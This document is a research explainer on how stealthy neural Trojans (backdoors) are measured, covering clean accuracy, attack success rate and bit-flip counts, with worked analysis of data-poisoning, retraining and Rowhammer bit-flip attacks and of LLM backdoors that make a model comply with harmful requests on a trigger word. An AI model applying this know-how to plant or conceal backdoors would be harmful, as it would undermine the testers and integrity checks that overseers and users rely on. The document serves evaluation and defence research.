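# Stealthiness metrics for neural Trojans: clean accuracy, attack success and the number of changed weights

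## What a neural Trojan is and who might notice it

A neural Trojan is a hidden behaviour in a trained neural network that appears only when an input carries a pattern chosen by an attacker. On other inputs, the network works much as its owner expects. Many researchers call a Trojan a "backdoor". *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) was an early paper to use the term, for malicious functions that a vendor hides in a trained network before giving it to a customer. Trojans exist in networks for speech, text and driving, but the usual measures of how well a Trojan is hidden were developed around image classifiers.

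### A classifier and its weights

An image classifier takes in an image as a long list of numbers and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". The class with the highest probability becomes the label. Between input and output lie layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before it by a table of weights, adds some constants (the biases) and applies a simple non-linear function φ:

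a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

Here a_i stands for the outputs of layer i, called its activations. Training adjusts the weights and biases so that the network labels as many examples in a large set correctly as possible, and they stay fixed afterward. A network with a Trojan can have the same layers as a clean one and differ only in its weights and biases.

To save memory, engineers often round the weights to 8-bit integers. *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) describes a common scheme that divides the largest weight in a layer by 127 to get a step size, then expresses every weight in the layer as a whole number of steps. Eight bits can hold the integers from −128 to 127. In the usual code, two's complement, the lowest bit counts for 1, the next for 2, and so on up to 64, while the top bit counts for −128. The pattern 00000101 therefore means 5. Flipping its lowest bit changes the weight to 4, which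 hardly matters, but flipping its top bit changes it to −123.

Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) explain in *SANAI* that flipping the bit in position j changes the integer by 2^j, so flipping the top bit moves the weight by half its range. They also point out that bits in memory can flip without an attack, for example because of low supply voltage, ageing chips or radiation. A network has many bits that could flip. ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier that Rakin and colleagues attacked, has 88 million weight bits, or about 11 million weights at eight bits each.

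### Trigger and target class

In the standard example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a classifier of US traffic signs to label ordinary signs correctly but to label stop signs with a small yellow square as speed-limit signs. The yellow square is the trigger, the pattern that sets off the Trojan. "Speed limit" is the target class, the label that the attacked network gives to inputs carrying the trigger. The network labelled 90.3% of the marked stop signs in the test images as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

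*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software platform for comparing attacks and defences, describes a trigger by its position in the image, its transparency and its pattern. It defines a Trojaned network as one that, with high probability, assigns inputs with the trigger to the target class and still labels inputs without it correctly.

A Trojan requires someone to tamper with the network, and that person can then choose the trigger freely. An adversarial example instead exploits a flaw already present in an untampered network, using an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong.

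### Three ways in

The attacker can poison the training data. BadNets, the method of Gu and colleagues, adds copies of training images that carry the trigger and a false label, so the network learns to link the trigger to that label while also learning to classify ordinary images. The victim is a customer who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a finished one. In a first experiment on handwritten digits, the researchers tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label, using a single bright pixel as the trigger. The error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell slightly. When the trigger was present, the network failed to give the attacker's label for at most 0.09% of digits.

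The Trojan can also survive some later training. When the researchers retrained the last layers of a Trojaned US traffic sign network to classify Swedish signs, it labelled 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network without the Trojan, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

An attacker without the training data can retrain a finished network on substitute data. Companies often publish a network and keep its data private, but Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, showed that this gives little protection. Their method, which later papers call Trojan NN, generates artificial inputs from the network and retrains some of its layers on them, with and without the trigger. This takes minutes to hours, while the original training may have taken weeks or months. In a face-recognition network, the trigger was a small,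 half-transparent stamp, and the network identified stamped photographs of several other people as one particular actor. Across the networks they attacked, the error rate on the original test data went up by 2.35% on average, a larger increase than in the digit experiment.

The third route is to attack the network after it has been deployed. *BARE-AI* (2026), which describes a hardware monitor for such attacks, explains that a model's weights take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, too much to keep on the processor chip, so they are stored in main memory. Rowhammer is a fault of that kind of memory, in which a program that repeatedly accesses certain rows of cells causes some bits in neighbouring rows to flip. Rakin and colleagues worked out which flips would turn a clean network into a Trojaned one. They report that flipping 84 of ResNet-18's 88 million weight bits was enough to send 92%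 of triggered test images to the target class. Their attacker needs to know the network's structure and weights and have a small batch of test images, but does not interfere with training. Their paper also combined accuracy, attack success and the number of changed weights into one Stealthiness Ratio.

There are other routes. For example, an attacker who controls the design can add an extra module to the network, though Pang and colleagues note that a check of the model's specification may expose the module.

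Rakin and colleagues tested their attack on three public image collections, which other work on Trojans also uses widely:

- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training and 10,000 for testing.
- SVHN holds photographs of street numbers, 73,257 for training and 26,032 for testing, with one class for each digit.
- ImageNet is much larger and, in its usual form, has 1,000 classes.

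### Who might notice

Several people and programs have a chance of noticing a Trojan, and they differ in what they can examine and when.

| Observer | What the observer needs | When |
|---|---|---|
| Tester with ordinary inputs | Labelled images and the network's answers | Mostly before deployment |
| Inspector of weights or activations | The network's interior, and usually some clean images | Mostly before deployment |
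| Integrity check | The stored weights and a trusted record of them | At loading, or while the network runs |
| Monitor of incoming inputs | Live inputs and the network's response to them | After deployment |
| Person looking at the image | The training images, or the live image or scene | Before or after deployment |

Gu and colleagues had the tester in mind as the observer. Their customer holds back a set of images, measures the network's accuracy on them and accepts the network if its accuracy reaches an agreed minimum. None of those images contains the trigger, because they are all clean. According to the taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards body, indiscriminate poisoning damages a model's performance on everything and usually shows up in standard performance measurements, whereas a Trojan affects only a small set of target samples.

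A careful tester might still have found something odd in the traffic-sign network. With the yellow-square Trojan, its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the Trojan-free network. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% when the trigger was a picture of a bomb. Whether the network passes an accuracy test can therefore depend on whether the tester checks each type of sign or only the average. Some of the drop may be chance variation between training runs, though, and a customer seldom has a Trojan-free version to compare with.

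Liu and colleagues compare neural Trojans with Trojans in ordinary software, where an analyst can work through the code and more or less figure out what it does. A neural network is harder to read because it is a set of tables of numbers with no stated meaning, so inspectors rely on statistics or search. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme on the subject run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, describes two main strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights. It is quick and does best on small models, when the inspector has a reference set of other models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the network to find a pattern that would set off a Trojan. It takes far more computing but was arguably more successful in the programme's contests.

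A hit does not prove that a network contains a Trojan either. Reese and colleagues found that networks nobody has tampered with can learn similar weaknesses from spurious correlations in their training data.

Gu and colleagues found neurons in their traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present. They did so by comparing activations on images with and without the trigger, which nobody can do directly without already having the trigger. Real inspectors start without it, but they still need a good deal of access and data. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 defences, including input filters and methods for removing Trojans as well as model inspection. Only one of the 17 works without access to the network's interior, and 15 need clean data.

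An integrity check only tests whether the weights have changed. *BridgeHammer* (2026) describes a check that computes a SHA-256 digest, a short fingerprint of the stored weights, and compares it with one made earlier offline. If the two differ, the system refuses to run the network. The check took 2.42 milliseconds for a network with 262 kibibytes of weights and 206 milliseconds for one with 24.3 mebibytes. In that prototype it ran once, at deployment, so it would not detect a bit that flipped later until somebody ran it again. The design by Rahaman and colleagues solves this problem by checking weights each time they pass from memory to the processor, and it can also repair a limited number of wrong bits.

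Input monitors work only while the network is running, and they catch a Trojan only if the attacker uses it. An attacker who uses the trigger once a year gives them few chances to detect it. Liu, Xie and Srivastava proposed anomaly detection on inputs in 2017 as one of three defences. Later monitors include a filter in the TrojanZoo collection that blends each incoming image with clean ones and examines how uncertain the network's outputs for the blends are.

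A person looking at the input might also notice the trigger. Anyone can see a yellow square on a stop sign, but few drivers would find it suspicious. Other triggers are harder to see. Pang and colleagues found that a single pixel is often enough, and newer attacks slightly warp the whole image. A trigger can also be a plainly visible object that belongs in the scene. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* describes a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians, with a Trojan that makes it label anyone wearing a military patch a civilian. The page adds that a trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or the network's users will become suspicious.

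Hiding a Trojan from one of these observers often does nothing to hide it from another, and can make it easier for another to detect. Xu and colleagues report that WaNet, an attack that warps images too subtly for people to notice, produces internal activations that separate clearly from those of clean images. Adap-patch, an attack that avoids this separation, uses a patch that a person can spot. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the traces that ten attacks left in the inputs, internal features and parameters. No family of attacks kept these traces consistently small in all three.

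Timing can matter as much as the size of the trace. If a vendor delivers a network with a BadNets Trojan and the customer fingerprints the weights on arrival, later fingerprints will match because the first one recorded the Trojaned weights. An inspection before the network enters service could catch this Trojan, but not one that an attacker inserts later by flipping 84 bits. The next fingerprint comparison would detect that change, as it would detect a single flipped bit. A claim that a Trojan is stealthy is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who might notice the Trojan, what access they have and when they check.

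## Clean accuracy and attack success rate

A customer who tests a network on ordinary images gets one number, the share of images that it labels correctly. Papers on Trojans nearly always report that number for the attacked network, next to a second one for how often the trigger works. Write f for the original network, f′ for the attacked one, T(x) for an input x with the trigger added, and t for the target class. On n ordinary test inputs x_i with correct labels y_i, clean accuracy is

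TA = 100 × (number of inputs with f′(x_i) = y_i) / n

The attack success rate uses m inputs to which the tester has added the trigger:

ASR = 100 × (number of inputs with f′(T(x_j)) = t) / m

Both formulas describe the attacked network alone. To judge what the attack did, one also needs the original network's results on the same inputs. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, made this comparison for language models. They ran a clean and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger. The same four combinations work for any classifier:

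| | Ordinary inputs | Inputs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | Original accuracy | Success rate without a Trojan |
| Attacked network | Clean accuracy (TA) | ASR |

For three of their attacks, the researchers measured how much the model's score for the target label rose relative to its score for the correct label. The trigger alone raised this relative score by at most 0.7 in a clean model, and the poisoned weights alone raised it by at most 2.9 on ordinary inputs. Together, the trigger and the poisoned weights raised it by 15 to 27.

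The names vary from paper to paper. Clean accuracy is also called CDA, CACC, CA or ACC. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) uses "clean accuracy" for the original network's score and "test accuracy" for the attacked network's. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), a paper on speech models, ASR stands for automatic speech recognition.

### The level and the drop

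Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) reported the original accuracy and the drop separately in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*. A BadNets Trojan lowered the accuracy of a German traffic sign classifier by 0.3 points, from 97.0% to 96.7%, and that of a face-recognition network by 3.4 points, from 87.9% to 84.5%. Most of the difference between the two final scores comes from face recognition being the harder task, and a reader who saw only those scores could not tell how much the attack had lowered accuracy.

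The drop in clean accuracy also depends on how many target classes the attacker chooses. When Tang and colleagues gave the traffic-sign network eight target classes instead of one, each with its own trigger, the drop for BadNets grew from 0.3 to 2.4 points, and the attack success rate fell from 97.4% to 52.3%.

A small drop in clean accuracy can be serious if the classes are uneven. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, attacked models that classify rows of a table. In one of their datasets, of credit card transactions, 99.8% of the rows belong to one class. Clean models scored between 99.87% and 99.95%. A model that labeled every transaction legitimate would score 99.8%, so the best of these models could stop catching fraud and lose only about 0.15 percentage points (our arithmetic). *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) reports an F1 score as well as accuracy. F1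 would fall sharply in such a case because it combines the share of a class's members that a model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct.

### How large a drop a tester could see

A test set is a sample, so a measured accuracy is partly luck. If a network labels a proportion p of all inputs correctly, its score on n random ones has a standard error, in percentage points, of

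100 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At an accuracy of 91.9%, the standard error is about 0.27 points on 10,000 images and 1.2 points on 500. If the tester knows exactly what accuracy to expect, a shortfall of two standard errors is reasonable grounds for suspicion, since chance alone would produce one that large only about 2% of the time.

Test sets for language tasks are often small. *BITE* (Yan, Gupta and Ren, 2022) used one with 500 questions, and *BadTemplate* (2026) used sets of 400 to 4,000 items. In the table, we apply the formula to several published set sizes, assuming 91.9% accuracy on each.

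| Test set | Items | Standard error (points) | Two standard errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam, in *BadTemplate* | 400 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| TREC questions, in *BITE* | 500 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| SST-2 film reviews, in *BITE* | 1,821 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| AG News, in *BadTemplate* | 4,000 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| SVHN | 26,032 | 0.17 | 0.3 |

The German traffic-sign collection has about 12,600 test images. At 97.0% accuracy, two standard errors on that many images are 0.3 points, the same as the BadNets drop, so a tester with the full set might just detect the drop. With 500 of the images, the standard error would be 0.76 points, and the tester would have almost no chance of detecting it.

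In practice, the expected accuracy is also a measurement. If the vendor measured it on a different sample of the same size, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single measurement, or about 0.39 points on 10,000 images and 1.7 on 500. A tester who has both networks can make this error much smaller by running them on the same images, because only the images that exactly one network gets right affect the difference. If those make up 1% of the set, the standard error falls to about 0.1 points on 10,000 images and 0.45 on 500.

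Training also adds variation. In the CatBack paper, Tajalli and colleagues trained one type of model on bank-marketing data. It scored 87.0% without poisoning and between 83.7% and 86.6% with it. The lowest score came from poisoning just 1% of the training data, while higher poisoning rates with the same target class all gave more than 86%. Most of the 3.3-point drop therefore probably came from an unlucky training run. To account for this variation, *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* repeats each experiment with five random seeds and reports the mean and standard deviation.

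### Prediction agreement

An attack on a finished network need not involve a new training run, so a tester with both versions can compare their labels image by image. Prediction agreement is the share of ordinary inputs on which the two give the same label:

Agreement = 100 × (number of inputs with f′(x_i) = f(x_i)) / n

Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, called this measure "stealthiness". Their attacker works in the supply chain and alters the circuits of a chip that runs the network. The designer then tests the chip with data that the attacker has not seen. Clements and Lao reported 100% agreement on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 in every variant of the attack. They measured success separately, as "effectiveness", and got 95% or more in nearly every case. Perfect agreement is much easier to reach with their Trojan because it responds to one chosen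 input, not to a pattern that works on any image.

Agreement does not depend on whether the labels are right. The original CIFAR-10 network was only a little over 80% accurate, and the altered chip repeated its mistakes as well as its correct predictions.

Accuracy is a much looser comparison. Two networks that are each 90% accurate on 10,000 images each make 1,000 errors. If they give the same wrong labels to the same images, they never disagree. If their errors fall on different images, they disagree on 2,000, or 20% of the set, so an attack could change a network's predictions on a fifth of the images without changing its accuracy. In general, networks with accuracies of a% and b% disagree on at least |a − b|% of inputs and can disagree on as many as (200 − a − b)%, up to a limit of 100%.

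Measuring agreement also takes fewer images than measuring accuracy. An unaltered copy running on the same hardware should match the original every time, so a single mismatch is evidence of a change. If an attack changes the labels of 1% of ordinary inputs, 500 random images have a 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%, chance of including at least one mismatch. The accuracy score on those 500 images would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, so it would probably not reveal the change. If the attack changes only 0.1% of labels, 500 images give a 39% chance of a mismatch, while 10,000 make one nearly certain. Even if all 10,000 labels match, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence.

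However, measuring agreement requires a trusted copy of the original network. A tester who can also read the suspect network's weights would do better to compare the weights directly, which would expose even a change that affects no labels. Agreement is most useful when the tester can't read the weights, for example because the network is inside a chip or behind a remote service. It helps less when the attacker poisoned the training data, because there may be no original to compare with, and networks from two clean training runs will also disagree on some images.

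### Which triggered inputs count

The biggest difference in how papers calculate ASR is whether they include inputs that already belong to the target class. The detection paper *DeBackdoor* (2025) notes that some papers exclude these inputs. Yan and colleagues exclude them.

Whether to count target-class images matters most when the attack is weak. Suppose an untouched network is 91.9% accurate on ten classes of equal size, spreads its errors evenly and ignores the trigger. It assigns 91.9% of target-class images and 0.9% of other images to the target class. Its attack success rate is therefore about 10% if target-class images are counted and about 1% if they are not. On a balanced two-class task, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative, an untouched network would score about 50% if target-class examples were counted.

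Counting target-class images raises a strong attack's success rate only slightly. With ten equally sized classes, a rate of 92% on the other nine becomes 92.8% if all target-class images keep their label, while a rate of 50% becomes 55%. The choice also affects the Stealthiness Ratio, which adds TA and ASR before subtracting 100.

Uneven classes can make the ASR almost meaningless. One of the credit card models in the CatBack paper reached 99.86% with "legitimate" as the target class. Tajalli and colleagues' formula does not exclude inputs that already belong to the target class. If the test included legitimate transactions, an untouched model would have scored about 99.8%. The same model's 99.99% with "fraud" as the target is far more impressive, because an untouched model would classify only about 0.2% of transactions as fraud.

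*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* uses a stricter rule, counting only inputs that the attacked model labels correctly without the trigger. If target-class inputs were also excluded, an unmodified network that ignores the trigger would score exactly zero. For untargeted attacks, the paper counts any change from a correct label to a wrong one as a success.

The meaning of a success rate also depends on the attacker's aim. Some Trojans send every input to one class, some send each class to a different one, and others act on a single source class. Gu and colleagues measured the 90.3% success rate in their traffic-sign network on stop signs alone. A success rate also applies only to the trigger as tested. Tang and colleagues report that a BadNets Trojan's success rate on faces could fall from 98.4% to 0% when the trigger moved to another part of the image.

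### Success without a Trojan

Some triggers change a model's answer even when there is no Trojan. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, trained some text classifiers on clean data and others on poisoned data, then gave both the same triggered sentences. One kind of trigger was a writing style, such as that of poetry or the Bible. The clean models assigned between 79% and 91% of the restyled sentences to the target class.

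| Trigger | Task | ASR, clean BERT model | ASR, poisoned BERT model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry style | Hate speech | 88.55% | 90.04% | 1.49 |
| Poetry style | Film reviews | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 |
| Sentence structure | Film reviews | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 |
| BadNets | Film reviews | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 |

The poetry trigger's ASR of 90% on hate speech overstates the attack's strength, because the Trojan contributed only about 1.5 points of it, by our arithmetic. Shen and colleagues found two reasons why clean models also score high. Restyling can produce sentences unlike anything in the training data, and they classed 21.1% of the poetry-style film reviews this way. It can also change a sentence's meaning so that the target label becomes correct.

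One proposed metric, the attack success rate difference, subtracts the clean model's attack success rate (ASR) from the Trojaned model's. It measures what the Trojan adds better than the Trojaned model's ASR alone, but its maximum depends on the clean model. If the clean model already scores 89%, even a perfect Trojan can add only 11 points. Publishing both rates is safer, and *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* does this by giving a baseline ASR for the clean model.

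### Scoring language models

When a language model answers in free text instead of choosing a label from a fixed list, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a correct answer and what counts as a successful attack. *BadTemplate* counts an answer as correct if it contains the right label, so an answer that names both the right label and a wrong one could pass.

Attack success rates depend even more on how a paper judges success, so a rate of 90% can mean different things in two papers. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses a separate safety model to judge whether a trigger has made a model give harmful answers. It counts explicit refusals for a Trojan that makes the model refuse requests, and the attacker's chosen wrong label for one that distorts sentiment. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) searches generated comments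 for the attacker's web link and generated code for particular vulnerabilities.

In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) planted a Trojan that makes a model comply with harmful requests when a rare trigger word is present. Their ASR is the share of harmful requests with the trigger that the model does not refuse. Their clean accuracy is the share of harmful requests without the trigger that it does refuse. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would score 100% on this measure of clean accuracy.

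The four models Makhlouf and colleagues tested had attack success rates between 85.7% and 95.2%. TinyLlama had the highest clean accuracy, 98.7%, while GPT-2 and Mistral-7B each had 78.9%. The researchers take higher clean accuracy as a sign of better stealth, but it only measures how often a model refuses harmful requests that lack the trigger. TinyLlama would comply with about one in 77 such requests and GPT-2 with about one in five. Determining whether the attack caused those lapses would also require each model's refusal rate before the attack.

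### When papers equate clean accuracy with stealth

Like Makhlouf and colleagues, other researchers link clean accuracy to stealthiness. In the CatBack paper, Tajalli and colleagues write that high clean accuracy ensures a model's stealthiness, though they also test the attack against several defences. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* uses the unpoisoned system's performance as the baseline for stealth and concludes that the attack preserves it in all settings. Yan and colleagues are more careful, calling clean accuracy stealthiness "at the model level" and separately assessing whether the poisoned text looks natural or suspicious.

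Other recent papers distinguish accuracy from stealth. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) treats accuracy on a general knowledge benchmark as utility, and measures resistance to defences separately. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* measures stealth by how often a security auditor misses the malicious instructions and how often the model gives the attacker's output without the trigger. It reports accuracy as a third measure. The rate of accidental triggering is a useful addition because an ordinary user might see the resulting output.

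Tang and colleagues' experiments show that a Trojan can barely affect clean accuracy and still be detected. On German traffic signs, BadNets lowered accuracy by 0.3 points and the retraining method of Liu, Ma and colleagues lowered it by only 0.16, but two detectors with access to the network's internals and a set of clean images flagged both Trojans. Tang and colleagues' own attack, which adds a small module, caused no measurable drop and evaded both detectors. They attribute the evasion to training that keeps the module inactive on ordinary inputs, which weakens the internal signals these detectors use. High clean accuracy is therefore evidence that a Trojan will escape a tester who only runs ordinary inputs, but little evidence that it will escape someone who can inspect the network.

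ASR measures the effect of an attack, not how well the attack is hidden. Shen and colleagues class BadNets as an unstealthy attack on text because inserting a fixed word or sentence makes the text less fluent, yet it had a perfect success rate in their tests. A high ASR also doesn't indicate whether a Trojan will survive an attempt to remove it. Zeng and colleagues compared Trojans trained on falsely labelled examples with Trojans trained on correctly labelled ones. On a news classification task, both kinds began with success rates above 94%. A defence called BEEAR cut the rates of the Trojans trained on false labels to between 15% and 24% but left those of the Trojans trained on correct labels above 91%. Another defence, RepGuard, had roughly the opposite effect.

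A claim of stealth still needs an ASR, because an attack that does nothing is easy to hide. An unaltered network agrees perfectly with itself and loses no accuracy. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* recommends that papers report clean accuracy and ASR alongside separate evidence of stealth, and that they not call an attack with faint traces and a low ASR a stealthy success without qualification.

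## Counting changed weights and flipped bits

Clean accuracy and attack success rate both come from running the network. The third number in many attack papers comes from comparing the stored network before and after the attack, and it has two possible units. The changed-weight count, w_b, is the number of weights whose value differs between the two versions. The bit-flip count, n_b, is the number of stored bits that differ, which mathematicians call the Hamming distance. If θ_i is a weight in the original network and θ′_i is the same weight after the attack, then

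w_b = number of weights i with θ′_i ≠ θ_i

n_b = sum over all weights of the number of bit positions where θ_i and θ′_i differ

In a network of 8-bit weights, each changed weight has between one and eight flipped bits, so n_b lies between w_b and 8w_b.

In *ProFlip*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) reported both counts for an attack on networks with 8-bit weights. The two counts can rank results differently. On ResNet-18, the attack changed three weights and flipped seven bits for one CIFAR-10 target class, but changed two weights and flipped 12 bits for another.

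The number of changed weights also depends on whether biases are included. In VGG-16, another image classifier, ProFlip altered biases, so a strict count of weights would be zero. Chen and colleagues count changed "elements", which include both weights and biases, and w_b makes sense only if it also includes both.

### Size and location

Neither count registers how far a weight moved. The table shows four changes to a single 8-bit weight, by our arithmetic.

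| Change | w_b | n_b | Distance moved (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 (lowest bit flips) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 to −123 (top bit flips) | 1 | 1 | 128 |
| 0 to −1 (all bits flip) | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 127 to −128 (all bits flip) | 1 | 8 | 255 |

The first two rows have the same counts, although one change is 128 times larger than the other. In the third row, every bit flips but the weight's value hardly changes.

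A norm measures the size of a change. The most common one, the Euclidean norm, squares the change in each weight, adds up the squares and takes the square root:

‖θ′ − θ‖ = √( Σ (θ′_i − θ_i)² )

A change that touches far more weights can have a smaller L2 norm. Moving one weight by 128 steps gives a norm of 128, while moving 10,000 weights by one step each gives a norm of 100. Steps also differ in size between layers, so flipping a top bit moves a weight by different amounts in different layers. In each layer, the move is slightly larger than the magnitude of the layer's largest weight.

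Full-precision networks store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, so the effect of flipping one bit depends on its position. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weight of 0.75, which a single flip can change to 0.875, 1.5, −0.75 or about 2.5 × 10^38. Li and colleagues add in their conference slides that flipping the top bit of the exponent makes the whole network malfunction, while flipping a bit of the mantissa, which holds the number's digits, changes the weight too little to insert a Trojan.

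The same researchers ran an experiment in which every altered network had exactly one changed weight (w_b = 1). They set each of the 5,120 weights in the last layer of a ResNet-18 in turn to six values between 1 and 40, and raised the input to that weight to imitate a trigger. Many of the weights gave a high attack success rate with little loss of accuracy at values up to 30, but noticeably fewer did at 40.

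The location of the flipped bits matters as much as their number. Chen and colleagues note that flipping a limited number of bits at random gives a very low attack success rate. They also tested the 2019 method of Rakin and colleagues, which changes only the last layer, on VGG-16 with the SVHN street numbers. It flipped 565 bits and left the network with a clean accuracy of 73.9% and an attack success rate of 73.8%. ProFlip flipped 20 bits in an earlier layer and reached 95.3% and 94.5%.

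### Why attackers count flips

Counts are worth reporting, even though they reveal little about the change itself, mainly because each flip takes effort for an attacker who relies on memory faults. *WBP*, which describes an attack on networks during fine-tuning, points out that ordinary training-based poisoning updates all the weights, which is impractical with memory faults. In *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips*, Bai, Gao and colleagues (2022) re-created Trojan NN, the retraining method of Liu, Ma and colleagues, and found that it changed 19,215 bits in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 155,550 on ImageNet.

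An attacker cannot flip just any bit, either. Li and colleagues explain that the memory cells that can flip are sparse and unpredictably placed, so it is hard to find several that match the bits the attacker wants to change. An access pattern that flips one cell often fails on another. The team found 22,918 cells that would flip on their two test machines. About half flipped from 0 to 1 and the rest from 1 to 0, so the attacker also needs cells that flip in the right direction.

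An attack quickly becomes harder as the number of bits it must flip grows. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of flipping each required bit, independently of the others. All the flips would then succeed 28% of the time in a 12-bit attack and about 0.014% of the time in an 84-bit attack. Real chances differ from cell to cell, and an attack might still work with some flips missing, but this steep drop is why Li and colleagues call tens or hundreds of flips infeasible in their slides.

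The researchers' labels for their measurements fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues use n_b to measure an attack's efficiency and clean accuracy to measure its stealthiness. Li and colleagues do the same but report the drop in accuracy instead of its level. Bai and colleagues write that limiting the flips makes an attack "efficient and practical". According to *Tossing in the Dark* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024), inserting a Trojan at run time is stealthier than poisoning the training data because the attack happens after deployment, but it is harder because it takes a set of flips.

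Defenders can also use the number of flipped bits to measure how much extra work a defence creates for the attacker. Chen and colleagues tried storing a network's most vulnerable parameters in a different form. Against the defended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ProFlip's success rate fell from 97.9% to 73.7%, even with 111 flips instead of 12. Bai and colleagues found that their attack, HPT, needed 43 flips instead of 12 to get back to a success rate of about 93% against an existing defence, although the defence lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images from 94.8% to 88.6%.

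### From 84 flips to one

The published counts of flipped bits fell quickly. The attack of Rakin and colleagues took 84 flips on CIFAR-10 in 2019. ProFlip needed 12 in 2021, and HPT needed about 10 in 2022. In 2025, Li and colleagues presented OneFlip, which needs only one. They report an average success rate of 99.6% and an average accuracy loss of 0.06 percentage points for full-precision networks on four image datasets. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) also extends the result to quantized networks, whose weights are rounded to a small set of values. Its attack, SoleFlip, had an average success rate of 98.9% and an average accuracy loss of 0.0%.

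The table gives individual results for three of these attacks. The fifth column shows how often the trigger worked on a network with no flipped bits.

| Attack | Network and images | Bit flips | ASR (%) | ASR, trigger alone (%) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFlip, Chen and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.9 | 51.0 | 2.8 |
| ProFlip | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 15 | 94.3 | 44.2 | 1.4 |
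| HPT, Bai and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 12 | 94.1 | 90.9 | 0.1 |
| HPT | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 10 | 95.2 | 70.5 | 0.9 |
| OneFlip, Li and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 99.96 | 14.3 | 0.01 |
| OneFlip | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | 1 | 99.3 | 0.7 | 0.003 |

The trend is real, but the individual counts are less comparable than they look. For example, four different counts have been reported for the method of Rakin and colleagues. Their own figure is 84 flips. Chen and colleagues compared ProFlip with a version that flips 413 bits, because its accuracy and success rate were closer to ProFlip's. That version changes a preset 150 weights, with about 2.8 flips per weight. Bai and colleagues counted 540 flips when they ran the published code, and Li and colleagues needed about 2,051 after adapting it to full-precision weights. ProFlip's reduction in flips is therefore 34-fold relative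 to the 413-flip version and sevenfold relative to the 84-flip version.

The number of flips also depends on the target class. On ImageNet, HPT needed ten flips for one class but 14 for the class that Chen and colleagues used, with a 4.3-point loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ProFlip needed 4 to 12 flips, depending on the class.

The type of network can matter far more. ProFlip needed 12 flips on ResNet-18, but *Deep-TROJ* (Ahmed, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists it at 1,380 flips on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The attack success rate was 95.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 79.7% to 70.5%.

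### What the trigger contributes

A low flip count can also mean that the trigger causes most of the misclassifications without the flips. With HPT on CIFAR-10, a trigger optimised for the unaltered network already sent 90.9% of images to the target class. Optimising the trigger together with 12 flips raised this to 94.1%, a gain of 3.2 points, compared with 24.7 points on ImageNet. Bai and colleagues optimised a separate trigger for each case, so these differences do not exactly isolate the effect of the flips, but they show that HPT's low count on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that the Trojan uses flips efficiently.

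With OneFlip, by contrast, the trigger alone succeeded 14.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, and the flip alone succeeded 10.2% of the time. Both rates are near the 10% that a ten-class network would score by chance if the test includes images from the target class. Together, the trigger and the flip succeeded 99.96% of the time, so one flip added roughly 86 points to the trigger's success rate.

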